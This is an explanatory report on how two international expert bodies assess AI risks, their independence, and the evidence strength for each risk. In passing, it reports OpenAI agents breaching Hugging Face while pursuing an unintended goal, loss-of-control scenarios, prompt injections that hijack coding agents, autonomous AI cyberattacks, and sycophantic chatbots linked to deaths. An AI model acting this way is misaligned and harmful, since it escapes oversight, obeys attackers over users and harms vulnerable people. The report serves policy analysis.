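# What experts agree on about the risks and benefits of AI, and how diplomats and policymakers are told

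## Which bodies report what experts think about AI?

Two international bodies publish regular assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. The older one, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). The newer one is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 experts the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Both bodies do evidence synthesis, which means they collect and weigh existing research, rather than run experiments, and tell officials what it supports and where it falls short. Various surveys, forecasts and open letters also report what experts think. When a minister is told that "experts agree" on something about AI, the claim could come from any of these sources, which support quite different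 conclusions.

### What the assessments are about

"AI" has meant different things at different times. The *Preliminary Report* (the UN report) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) loosely describes it as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and adds that current systems all learn from data.

Most of the UN report, and all of the Safety Report, concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems, like the models behind chatbots, that can do many kinds of task. Narrow AI does one job, like playing chess or ranking search results. The second edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts models that predict the structure of biological molecules as general-purpose, though they may seem narrow to a newcomer, because scientists can adapt the same model to a range of other problems, such as working out how proteins interact.

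Developers train such a system on enormous amounts of text, images or other data instead of writing its rules by hand. The system is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Each time the model makes a mistake, the training procedure alters the strength of some connections. Over many corrections, the model picks up patterns that no programmer put there, and it can apply them to new material. The method works very well, but developers cannot predict everything a new model will be able to do or reliably explain why it gave a particular answer.

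A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term refers to different models as newer ones overtake them. A 2024 finding about "frontier models" describes systems that are now well behind the most capable ones, which readers can't tell from the term alone.

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools and with little supervision. An ordinary chatbot answers a question about flights with text, while an agent might open a browser, compare prices and buy the ticket. Agents can also create files or hand parts of a job to other agents. Because an agent can work without a person checking each step, people have less chance to catch a mistake before it does damage. Both bodies therefore treat agents as a separate problem.

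### Why so little is settled

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so researchers haven't had time to follow children who use chatbots through all their years of school, or workers who use them through a whole career. Bengio and colleagues point out that even when researchers see a change in how people behave, they often can't tell whether it will last or is a temporary adjustment to a new tool.

AI also changes faster than research does. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer during the year it might take to design, run and publish an experiment. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for these models, top scores rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Once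 models score near the maximum on a test, researchers can no longer use it to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. The Safety Report is also affected by the pace of change. Its 2026 edition came out in February and drew on evidence published before December 2025, so its newest material was about two months old on release.

AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. According to the UN Panel, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. These firms also largely design the safety tests for their own products. The law in some places requires certain disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and companies keep internal models that are more capable than anything the public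 can use. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, such as when it protects trade secrets or keeps a model secure. Company research can be sound, but readers outside the firm often can't tell a careful test from a careless one.

Better access would not fix everything, though, because test results are a poor guide to how models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions.

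Officials want good evidence before they act, but if they wait for conclusive findings, they may lose the chance to prevent the harm. Both bodies call this the evidence dilemma. It is also why expert opinion carries so much weight in this field. Where measurements are missing, officials rely on experts' judgement, so it matters a good deal how that judgement was collected.

### Consensus, and things that resemble it

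A scientific consensus is wide, though not necessarily unanimous, agreement based on evidence among the people qualified to judge a question. A hunch is not a consensus even if nearly every researcher shares it, and a strong result is not yet a consensus if half the field rejects it. A consensus exists independently of any document that reports it.

Experts in a field may also agree on some questions and disagree on others. The interim version of the Safety Report, published in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, found that the capabilities of general-purpose AI were advancing rapidly by many measures, but that experts disagreed on whether future progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Who counts as qualified also depends on the question. Someone who trains language models for a living knows a lot about how they fail, but may know no more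 than a layperson about labour markets or the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon.

Governments receive expert opinion about AI through three channels: evidence syntheses, expert elicitations and signed statements. Each differs from a consensus in its own way.

The UN report is an evidence synthesis, and the General Assembly asked its authors to document scientific consensus and disagreement. But its wording is what a committee of 40 people could agree on. The disclaimer describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The Safety Report's arrangement is looser still. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it.

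None of this makes the texts unreliable. A sentence that has got past dozens of reviewers is probably more careful than what any one of them would have written alone. It may also be blander, if reaching agreement meant removing whatever somebody objected to, and readers can't tell from the finished text whether that happened. Some sentences also report measurements rather than expert opinion. Bengio and colleagues are reporting on experts when they write that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", but their statement that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software is a measurement, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how many experts agree with it.

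Expert elicitation means asking specialists for structured judgements or probabilities where data are missing. A synthesis such as the 2026 Safety Report can include elicitation. Its writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to include forecasts of what AI will be able to do. One common format is the Delphi study, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires, see the group's answers between rounds and may revise their own. In a survey, many researchers answer the same questions once, on their own.

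Averaging survey answers can hide disagreement. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the chance of some event, and 50 say 1% while the other 50 say 39%. The average is 20%, which none of them believes, and reporting that "experts put the chance at 20%" makes an evenly divided field look as if it shares a moderate view. An average also leaves out the respondents' reasons, so readers can't tell whether the answers rest on evidence or instinct, and it covers only the people who chose to reply. Surveys are still useful for showing how far apart experts are, which the syntheses do badly.

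People who sign a public statement are endorsing a text that somebody else has usually drafted. In July 2026, for instance, *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered an open letter calling for action on economic disruption that AI might cause in the near term. Such a letter is quick to produce, and signatories can use it to demand action, whereas the Safety Report and the UN Panel inform policy without making recommendations. But it is weak evidence of what a field thinks, because the organisers choose the wording and whom to approach, and nobody records how many people read the text and declined to sign. A thousand signatures could represent most of a profession or a small part of it. A letter does show that its signatories were willing to hold the view publicly, which is sometimes newsworthy because of who they are.

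### How the two assessments came about

The Safety Report goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments attending issued a declaration that warned of particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, and they asked for a shared evidence base. Britain commissioned the report, and the interim version came out on 17 May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, the month before a summit in Paris.

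Annual publication soon proved too slow. In the article *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio and his two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explained why they were publishing an early update. The *First key update* (2025) came out on 15 October, and a second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) followed in November. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the report's Office of the Chair.

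That edition is narrower than the 2025 edition, partly to complement the UN Panel. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition covered. The omission of privacy, for example, is therefore not evidence that experts have stopped worrying about it.

The UN's effort started at almost the same time as Bletchley. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. In September 2024 that body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments, and member states took up both ideas the same month in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. On 26 August 2025, General Assembly resolution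 79/325 created the UN Panel, which is to supply the science, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments are to discuss it.

Support for such a panel was wide but not unanimous. *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American vote matters more than the count suggests because the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, according to the UN Panel.

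The new members had only a few months to write the UN report. They released it on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue, scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. In June, the United Nations (2026) announced that the Panel would present its findings to governments on the opening day. The report is preliminary. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the second Dialogue will meet in New York in May of that year.

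The UN Panel issues thematic briefs between its annual reports, and it published the first on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel described the breach as a case where three long-discussed conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a goal its makers did not intend, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

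Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. The later statement is partly a reversal, but the two also differ partly because they define loss of control differently. The Safety Report uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The UN Panel's definition is broader and covers situations in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face breach ended when people halted it. The Panel does not forecast a severe loss of control, but it says this uncertainty is not a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

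## Who writes the expert reports, and how independent are they?

Bengio had a leading part in both the Safety Report's statement on loss of control and the UN Panel's later one, so the two statements are not fully independent. Still, the two groups choose their authors and finalize their texts in quite different ways, which affects how far a reader should trust the statements in either report.

### How the Safety Report is made

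More than 100 experts contribute to the Safety Report. Writers draft the chapters, other specialists comment on them, and Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility for the text.

Governments take part through an advisory panel nominated by some 30 states and international bodies. The panel gives only technical feedback. Its members can point out an error or a missing study, but they can't remove a sentence because their government dislikes it.

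One person is in charge and can always settle disagreements, which helps when the report has to come out every year. But close calls then rest on the judgement of a single scientist, Bengio, who is well known for his public warnings about AI. A reader who thinks those warnings are overdone has some reason to check the close calls, though dozens of other specialists have also reviewed the drafts.

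The British government provides the secretariat and publishes the report. Its officials don't decide what the experts conclude, but they organise the work and work for a government with its own AI policy.

### How the UN Panel got its members and its text

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the UN Panel's open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them all. Because he recommended only as many people as there were seats, governments had no other candidates to choose between, and most of the selection happened inside the UN. The criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions and between men and women, with "due consideration" for people whom governments had nominated. No nationality could have more than two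 seats. The *FAQ* doesn't explain how the UN weighed these criteria against each other.

The Panel is less geographically dispersed than its members' nationalities suggest. Only two members are American, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists at least eight with posts at American universities, including the members from Senegal, Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. A seat for a developing country therefore doesn't always go to somebody who works in one.

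Members serve three-year terms as individuals, with the status of UN "experts on mission". The UN Panel says each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

Bengio described how the members worked when he and Ressa addressed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members ranked seven working groups by preference and joined the ones where they thought they had most to offer. The groups' subjects included the science of AI, economics, security, human rights and child safety. Any member could read another group's drafts or sit in on its meetings. In April they all met in Madrid for three days. Those discussions led to a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to handle urgent decisions about the text. Most members ended up with two or three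 meetings a week.

Ressa told journalists at the launch on 1 July that the Panel had written the report in "about a month and a half", with figures running through May, according to a United Nations transcript. The Panel has postponed wide consultation with outside experts until its later reports, so this one relies mainly on members checking each other's work.

In Madrid, members also discussed what to do if one of them objected to a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and answer yes or no. A refusal would be recorded at the end of the report but could not stop publication, and ultimately no member refused.

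So no single member, whether employed by a company or close to a government, could veto a finding that most of the others wanted. But members can still influence the wording long before the final vote. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She would have liked a stronger text. A member who found the drafts too alarming might describe the result of the same bargaining differently.

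UN staff helped write the UN Panel's report. The Panel lists three people from the United Nations University who helped edit and draft it, and nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, such as its human rights office and UNESCO. The three drafters answered to the Panel on content and to their university only on administration. When the British delegate asked on 19 June how panellists and non-panellists were dividing the drafting, the co-chairs stressed that it was collective but didn't explain the staff's part in it, so the list is the closest available answer.

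The Assembly's resolution confines the Panel to non-military uses of AI, which leaves a large gap in its report. The report omits autonomous weapons, as well as malicious uses of chemistry and biology to the extent that they are a military matter. The omission of weapons is therefore not evidence of how dangerous they are. Bengio told delegates that the Panel had avoided purely military questions, but that cyberattacks raise wider security problems because criminals and terrorists can use the same capabilities.

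### How the climate panel differs

People often compare the UN Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Governments sit in the IPCC's plenary, which sets the rules. They also help decide what the scientists will examine, review drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists are responsible for assessing the evidence and drafting the reports. A full cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

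An assessment of AI could not take that long and still be useful, because the systems it was planned to cover would be out of use by the time it was finished. Even at the slower of the doubling rates that the UN Panel cites for software tasks, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow more than a thousandfold in six years, if the trend lasted.

The UN Panel can respond quickly to events, and its first thematic brief was ready within months of the Hugging Face breach. But the Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. IPCC reviewers, by contrast, have years to find mistakes.

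The slower process also makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science afterwards, because the government has already accepted every line of the summary. No government has accepted any line of the UN report or the Safety Report, so a minister who dislikes a finding can dismiss it without contradicting anything the country has signed.

But line-by-line approval also gives each government a chance to weaken findings it doesn't like. Oweke writes that approval in the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. When a journalist asked Bengio about the comparison at the July launch, he mentioned the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. He said that people who had watched it happen had advised the UN Panel to keep the science clearly separate from the policy. According to the UN transcript, he argued that facts and preferences are different kinds of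 thing and that mixing them distorts the facts.

This argument seems right about approving a text but less convincing about choosing what goes into it. Scientists who give one risk a chapter and another a paragraph are already expressing a view of what matters, and keeping governments out of that decision leaves the experts' own preferences in it.

Before the Panel existed, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a University of Oxford white paper, proposed a mandate that would combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. Negotiators found the two hard to combine. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel needed protection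 from large technology companies. The negotiators couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that doesn't explain how the Panel should decide its rules of procedure.

That omission matters because the UN Panel has no plenary. In the IPCC, the plenary sets the rules on conflicts of interest and on how authors prepare reports and reach decisions. The UN Panel's bureau, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, has to write such rules itself and then apply them to its own colleagues. By keeping governments at a distance, the negotiators protected the text from political editing, but they also left the panel without the body that would normally write a conflict-of-interest policy.

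Governments can still tell the Panel what they would like. At the June meeting, India asked for equal attention to benefits, Russia wanted the work to serve mainly "the global majority", and the European Union suggested subjects for thematic briefs. Bengio asked the same governments to help pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid. None of these requests is binding, but the United Nations transcript makes it fairly clear that the Panel depends on the goodwill of some of the people it informs.

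### The argument over the UN Panel's independence

A week after the UN report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a detailed critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that readers have to take the Panel's independence on trust. They did not accuse anyone of having captured the Panel, and they wrote that they had no doubts about the integrity of its members.

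They would have liked a published method for how members weigh evidence, rank subjects and handle disagreement. They also think the report plays down disagreement. Bengio explained part of the method to the Assembly. He described the final sign-off and said members sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, but he did not say how large that majority had to be. The British delegate asked at the same meeting whether the Panel would publish its methodology, and neither co-chair answered.

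Another gap is that outside readers can't see members' disclosures of their interests. The United Nations requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Ressa added in June that they do this continually, and that the Panel restricts who can enter its meetings or see its documents. But without access to the disclosures, readers can't tell whether a member helped to write about a company in which that member has a stake.

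Tucker and colleagues describe how other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN Panel's confidentiality is not unusual by the IPCC's standard, but the Panel seems to lack such a committee, or at least a public account of who reads the forms and what happens when they find a problem.

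Four members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke doesn't name them, but from the United Nations biographies they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. They hold the seats of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so a count of members by nationality doesn't reveal their ties to American companies. Other members also have commercial ties. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing.

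The European Union has stricter rules for its own panel of AI experts. Under a regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), those experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which would presumably rule out all four of the American companies' employees on the UN Panel. But the European experts help officials enforce a law against particular companies, whereas the UN Panel summarises research. Companies hold so much of the knowledge about frontier models that a summary written without anybody from industry might well be worse. Four people out of 40 also can't outvote the rest, so the case for publishing their interests is stronger than the case for removing them.

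The UN Panel has criticised a developer. Its September brief concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. This is some evidence of independence, but not a very demanding test, because no member works for OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with it. Equally blunt findings about a member's employer would be stronger evidence.

The UN Panel thanks four donors for financial and in-kind contributions: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It doesn't disclose the amounts or any conditions, or separate cash from other help. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a body worried about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies should depend on three rich governments and a fund built on technology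 wealth. The UN may not have had much choice. At the July launch, Guterres complained that member states do not always pay their contributions in full or on time. The critics would prefer a pooled fund, so that no government's gift is tied to a particular piece of work.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A conflict of interest is a reason to examine a finding more closely, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong. Readers could have judged the matter for themselves if a full account of donors and their other investments had been published with the report in July.

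(Ties of this sort are hard to avoid in such a small field. Tech Policy Press, which published the Umeå critique, disclosed that it too has received grants from the Omidyar Network, and Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.)

Tucker and colleagues also argue that the UN Panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, even though the Panel itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety tests on their own systems. This criticism is fair for some of the sources. The Panel's reference list includes safety frameworks and technical reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its source for scores on Humanity's Last Exam is Scale AI, a company that sells training data to developers. The criticism applies less well to the research on doubling task lengths, which comes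 from METR, a non-profit group that tests models and doesn't sell any, although it needs developers' cooperation to examine unreleased ones.

The Panel could hardly have avoided using such sources, since outsiders often can't run the tests. But it could have briefly stated beside each figure who produced the data and whether anyone else had checked it.

Tucker and colleagues think the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems in little depth, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the Panel's definition of AI obscures the role of the people who design and train AI systems, compared with earlier wording from the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He does credit the Panel with a sentence elsewhere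 that blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment.

The table of contents only partly supports the critics. The Panel presents its main evidence under eight headings. Three are about the capabilities of AI, the companies that train frontier models, and agents. The other five cover unequal access, the conditions that make AI useful, the information people share, and human rights. Headings are a crude measure, and a short passage on catastrophe can dominate the press coverage. Without a published account of how the Panel ranked its subjects, neither side can settle the point.

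The thematic brief can also be read either way. Tucker and colleagues weren't sure that the Panel sets its own agenda. In July the Panel had listed several likely subjects for briefs, such as the environment, child safety and financial markets. Its first brief was about loss of control, which wasn't on the list, so the Panel evidently can choose its subjects and change them in response to events. But loss of control has long concerned Bengio, so the choice also fits the critics' suspicion.

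The UN Panel says that its secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN review or approval. In practice, its independence from the UN is less clear. Oweke writes that governments didn't want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. Staff do come from several agencies, but that office coordinates them and also employs the people who raise the Panel's money. Because the office has its own policy mandate, Tucker and colleagues want a strict separation between it and the scientific work.

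Much of this stems from a disagreement about secrecy. Ressa says confidentiality and closed meetings help protect the Panel from interference, because governments and companies can't pressure members over drafts they haven't seen. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and its responses to expert feedback. Both have a point. A member from a country with a heavy-handed government may speak more freely in private, and could stop doing so if the Panel published a record of who argued for what.

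The Panel could publish declarations of interest, donations and decision rules without revealing what any member said in a debate, and doing so would take little of the members' time. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published rules of procedure or a conflict-of-interest policy, though internal versions may exist. Having to write the first report in six weeks is a reasonable excuse for not having them ready, but that excuse will be much weaker when the first comprehensive report appears in 2027.

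### One scientist, two reports

The two reports have Bengio in common, and the UN report also draws directly on the Safety Report. Ressa told the General Assembly that the earlier work had been "an important source" and that the Panel had "relied upon" its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The UN report's reference list includes the Safety Report's 2026 edition twice, under separate numbers. Both reports use the phrase "evidence dilemma", which appeared in the Safety Report's January 2025 edition, before the UN Panel existed.

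Officials should therefore not count agreement between the two reports as two independent confirmations. If the Safety Report's writers misread a study and the UN Panel adopted their conclusion, both documents would contain the same mistake and would seem to support each other. The reports would overlap somewhat even if they had no people in common, because any panel on this subject has to read much the same studies.

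The agreement still has some value because the other 39 members of the UN Panel, including scientists from China, Russia and the United States, could have rejected the Safety Report's conclusions. Many of them come from fields such as law, medicine and children's rights, where people might think of different objections. Officials can best treat their acceptance as a second reading of the same evidence, in which another group of critics accepted the interpretation but added no new measurements.

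The references for each claim show which kind of agreement it is. For example, the UN Panel writes in its opening chapter that AI capabilities continue to progress across important areas, partly because of new training techniques and partly because models now do more computation while working on an answer. It cites only the Safety Report for that sentence.

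## Which risks do the expert reports agree on, and how strong is the evidence?

Both reports warn about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, sexual deepfakes, manipulation, chatbots that harm vulnerable people, and AI systems that escape human control. But officials can't tell how large a risk is from the reports' agreement that it exists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cautions that including a risk doesn't mean it is likely or severe, or that governments need to act on it.

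Some of the evidence is observed harm to real people or organisations. Some comes from controlled laboratory studies of how models behave or how people use them. The rest is projection from what we know now to events that haven't happened.

Neither body ranks the risks by the strength of the evidence. The UN Panel comes closest, with a list of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The list covers economy-wide productivity, jobs, malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by people outside governments, environmental costs, the AI supply chain, whether governance measures work, and the effects of AI on individuals and societies. These are only examples, so the evidence on a risk missing from the list isn't necessarily settled.

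The table sorts eight risks on the basis of what the two reports cite and what has happened since.

| Risk | Best evidence | Main weakness | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material | Observed harm | Nobody knows the total | Well documented |
| Cyberattacks | Observed harm | Unclear how much AI adds to the overall number of attacks | Well documented |
| Flattering chatbots and mental health | Individual cases, some of them in court | Little evidence about cause | Plausible, thin evidence |
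| Persuasion and disinformation | Large experiments | Few signs of a wide effect outside them | Plausible, thin evidence |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Laboratory tests | Knowledge is only part of making a weapon | Plausible, thin evidence |
| Concentration of power | Measured shares of computing power and models | The political harm is a projection | Plausible, thin evidence |
| Environmental costs | Rising demand for energy and water | No standard way to measure them | Real, but of unknown size |
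| Loss of control | Laboratory results and one serious incident | Experts dispute whether the worst outcomes are possible | Contested |

### Well documented: deepfakes and cyberattacks

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI, usually of a real person. Both reports treat sexual deepfakes as a harm that is already happening, mostly to women and girls. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. They also cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that somebody had made intimate images of them without their consent.

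The UN Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child abuse material online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-made images and videos of abuse in 2025.

These figures are all incomplete. The 8,000 items are only those that one organisation assessed, and a survey misses victims who don't know that the images exist. The UN Panel writes that AI-made child abuse material is "increasing exponentially", but it gives a count for only one year, which isn't enough to work out a growth rate. Bengio and colleagues are more careful, and find little expert consensus on how common AI-enabled extortion is, or how common AI-made abuse material is in schools, partly because victims and institutions are often reluctant to report incidents.

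People are also bad at spotting fakes. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants talked with a language model for five minutes and mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases, which helps explain how criminals can get money from people by impersonating a relative or a company executive. Warning labels on AI-made videos raised the share that viewers correctly identified from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Better detection would help against fraud, but it would do much less about sexual images of children, which do harm even when everyone who sees them knows they are fake.

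The evidence on cyberattacks has changed more since February than the evidence on any other risk. When the Safety Report came out, its strongest case was an intrusion from the previous autumn. One AI developer had reported that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the work involved, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. They thought the main obstacle was the length of the operations, because agents partway through a long one would run irrelevant commands, lose track of what they had done, or get stuck on simple errors.

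In July the UN Panel described a large jump in one of these skills, finding software flaws. That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model and other advanced systems found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, although automated testing tools had run the faulty code five million times. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

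Defenders found these flaws and could repair them, which helps Firefox users. But an attacker with the same model could have found them too, so the developers restricted access to it.

Reports of real attacks followed. DiMolfetta wrote in July that researchers had found AI identifying security flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of intrusions (*AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, 2026). In September an autonomous agent reportedly scanned a Spanish firm for weaknesses and then got into its files, though the investigation was still open when Fadilpašić wrote about it (*Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files*, 2026). The security company TrendAI analysed three more campaigns, including one against targets in Japan (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026).

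On 16 November, Google's threat intelligence group reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system called exploit_agent to run the first fully automated cyberattack, against a target in France (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). This was the case that the Safety Report had said was missing. Google described a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. Defenders can take some comfort that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, as Otto notes.

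The February report's statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack remained true for about nine months, so an official who still repeats it is giving out-of-date advice.

It is still unclear whether AI has made cyberattacks more common or more damaging overall. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, where criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money. They thought AI played a limited part in data theft and ransomware, probably secondary to other causes, although ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year. Some of the recorded increase may also come from better detection.

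Much of the evidence on how attackers use AI comes from companies that monitor their own products for misuse. These companies can't see attackers who run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Attackers therefore probably use AI more than the companies' reports suggest, but nobody knows how much more.

Attackers can also target AI systems themselves. They can hide instructions in a document or code that an agent will read, and the agent may then follow them as if they came from its user. The UN Panel cites research in which this worked on widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. That was the highest success rate, so the average was presumably lower.

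### Plausible, but thinly evidenced

For the next five risks, researchers have measured something fairly solid, but it is a step away from the harm that people worry about.

#### Flattering chatbots and mental health

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is mostly an annoyance when somebody wants feedback on an essay, but it can be dangerous when the user is paranoid or suicidal.

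The two reports give quite different impressions of how much is known. The UN Panel writes that sycophancy "has been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths". It describes testimony to the US Congress by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died after long and intimate exchanges with a chatbot that neither suggested he get help nor alerted an adult. Bengio and colleagues also mention isolated cases of psychosis and suicide, but find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

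Both statements can be true. A transcript can show that a chatbot responded terribly to a person in crisis, but not what would have happened to that person without the chatbot. Data from OpenAI suggest that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues convert into roughly 490,000 people. But among 700 million users, many would be ill anyway, and neither report compares users with similar people who don't use chatbots. People who already have mental health problems also seem to use chatbots more heavily, which would link heavy use to mental illness even if chatbots caused no harm.

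Studies of companion apps, which are designed for emotional conversation, are just as mixed. Some find more loneliness among heavy users, some find less, and others find no effect. The UN Panel reports that at least 24% of American adults have turned to chatbots for therapy or companionship, and that studies found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. With that many users, even a small effect would matter, and a government could reasonably require safer responses to users in crisis before researchers have established whether chatbots cause harm.

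#### Persuasion and disinformation

There is good laboratory evidence that AI can persuade people. In one experiment with almost 26,000 participants, AI-written text moved people's views on policy by 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for human-written text. In another, people who discussed trivia questions with a model changed their beliefs about the right answer by 17 points, compared with 9 for people who talked to another person. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI is often at least as persuasive as people who aren't experts in persuasion.

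The UN Panel adds that developers can make a model more persuasive on purpose. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, so a model that shifted opinion by 8 points could shift it by about 12. Between 15% and 40% of such models' claims were probably misinformation, and the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones.

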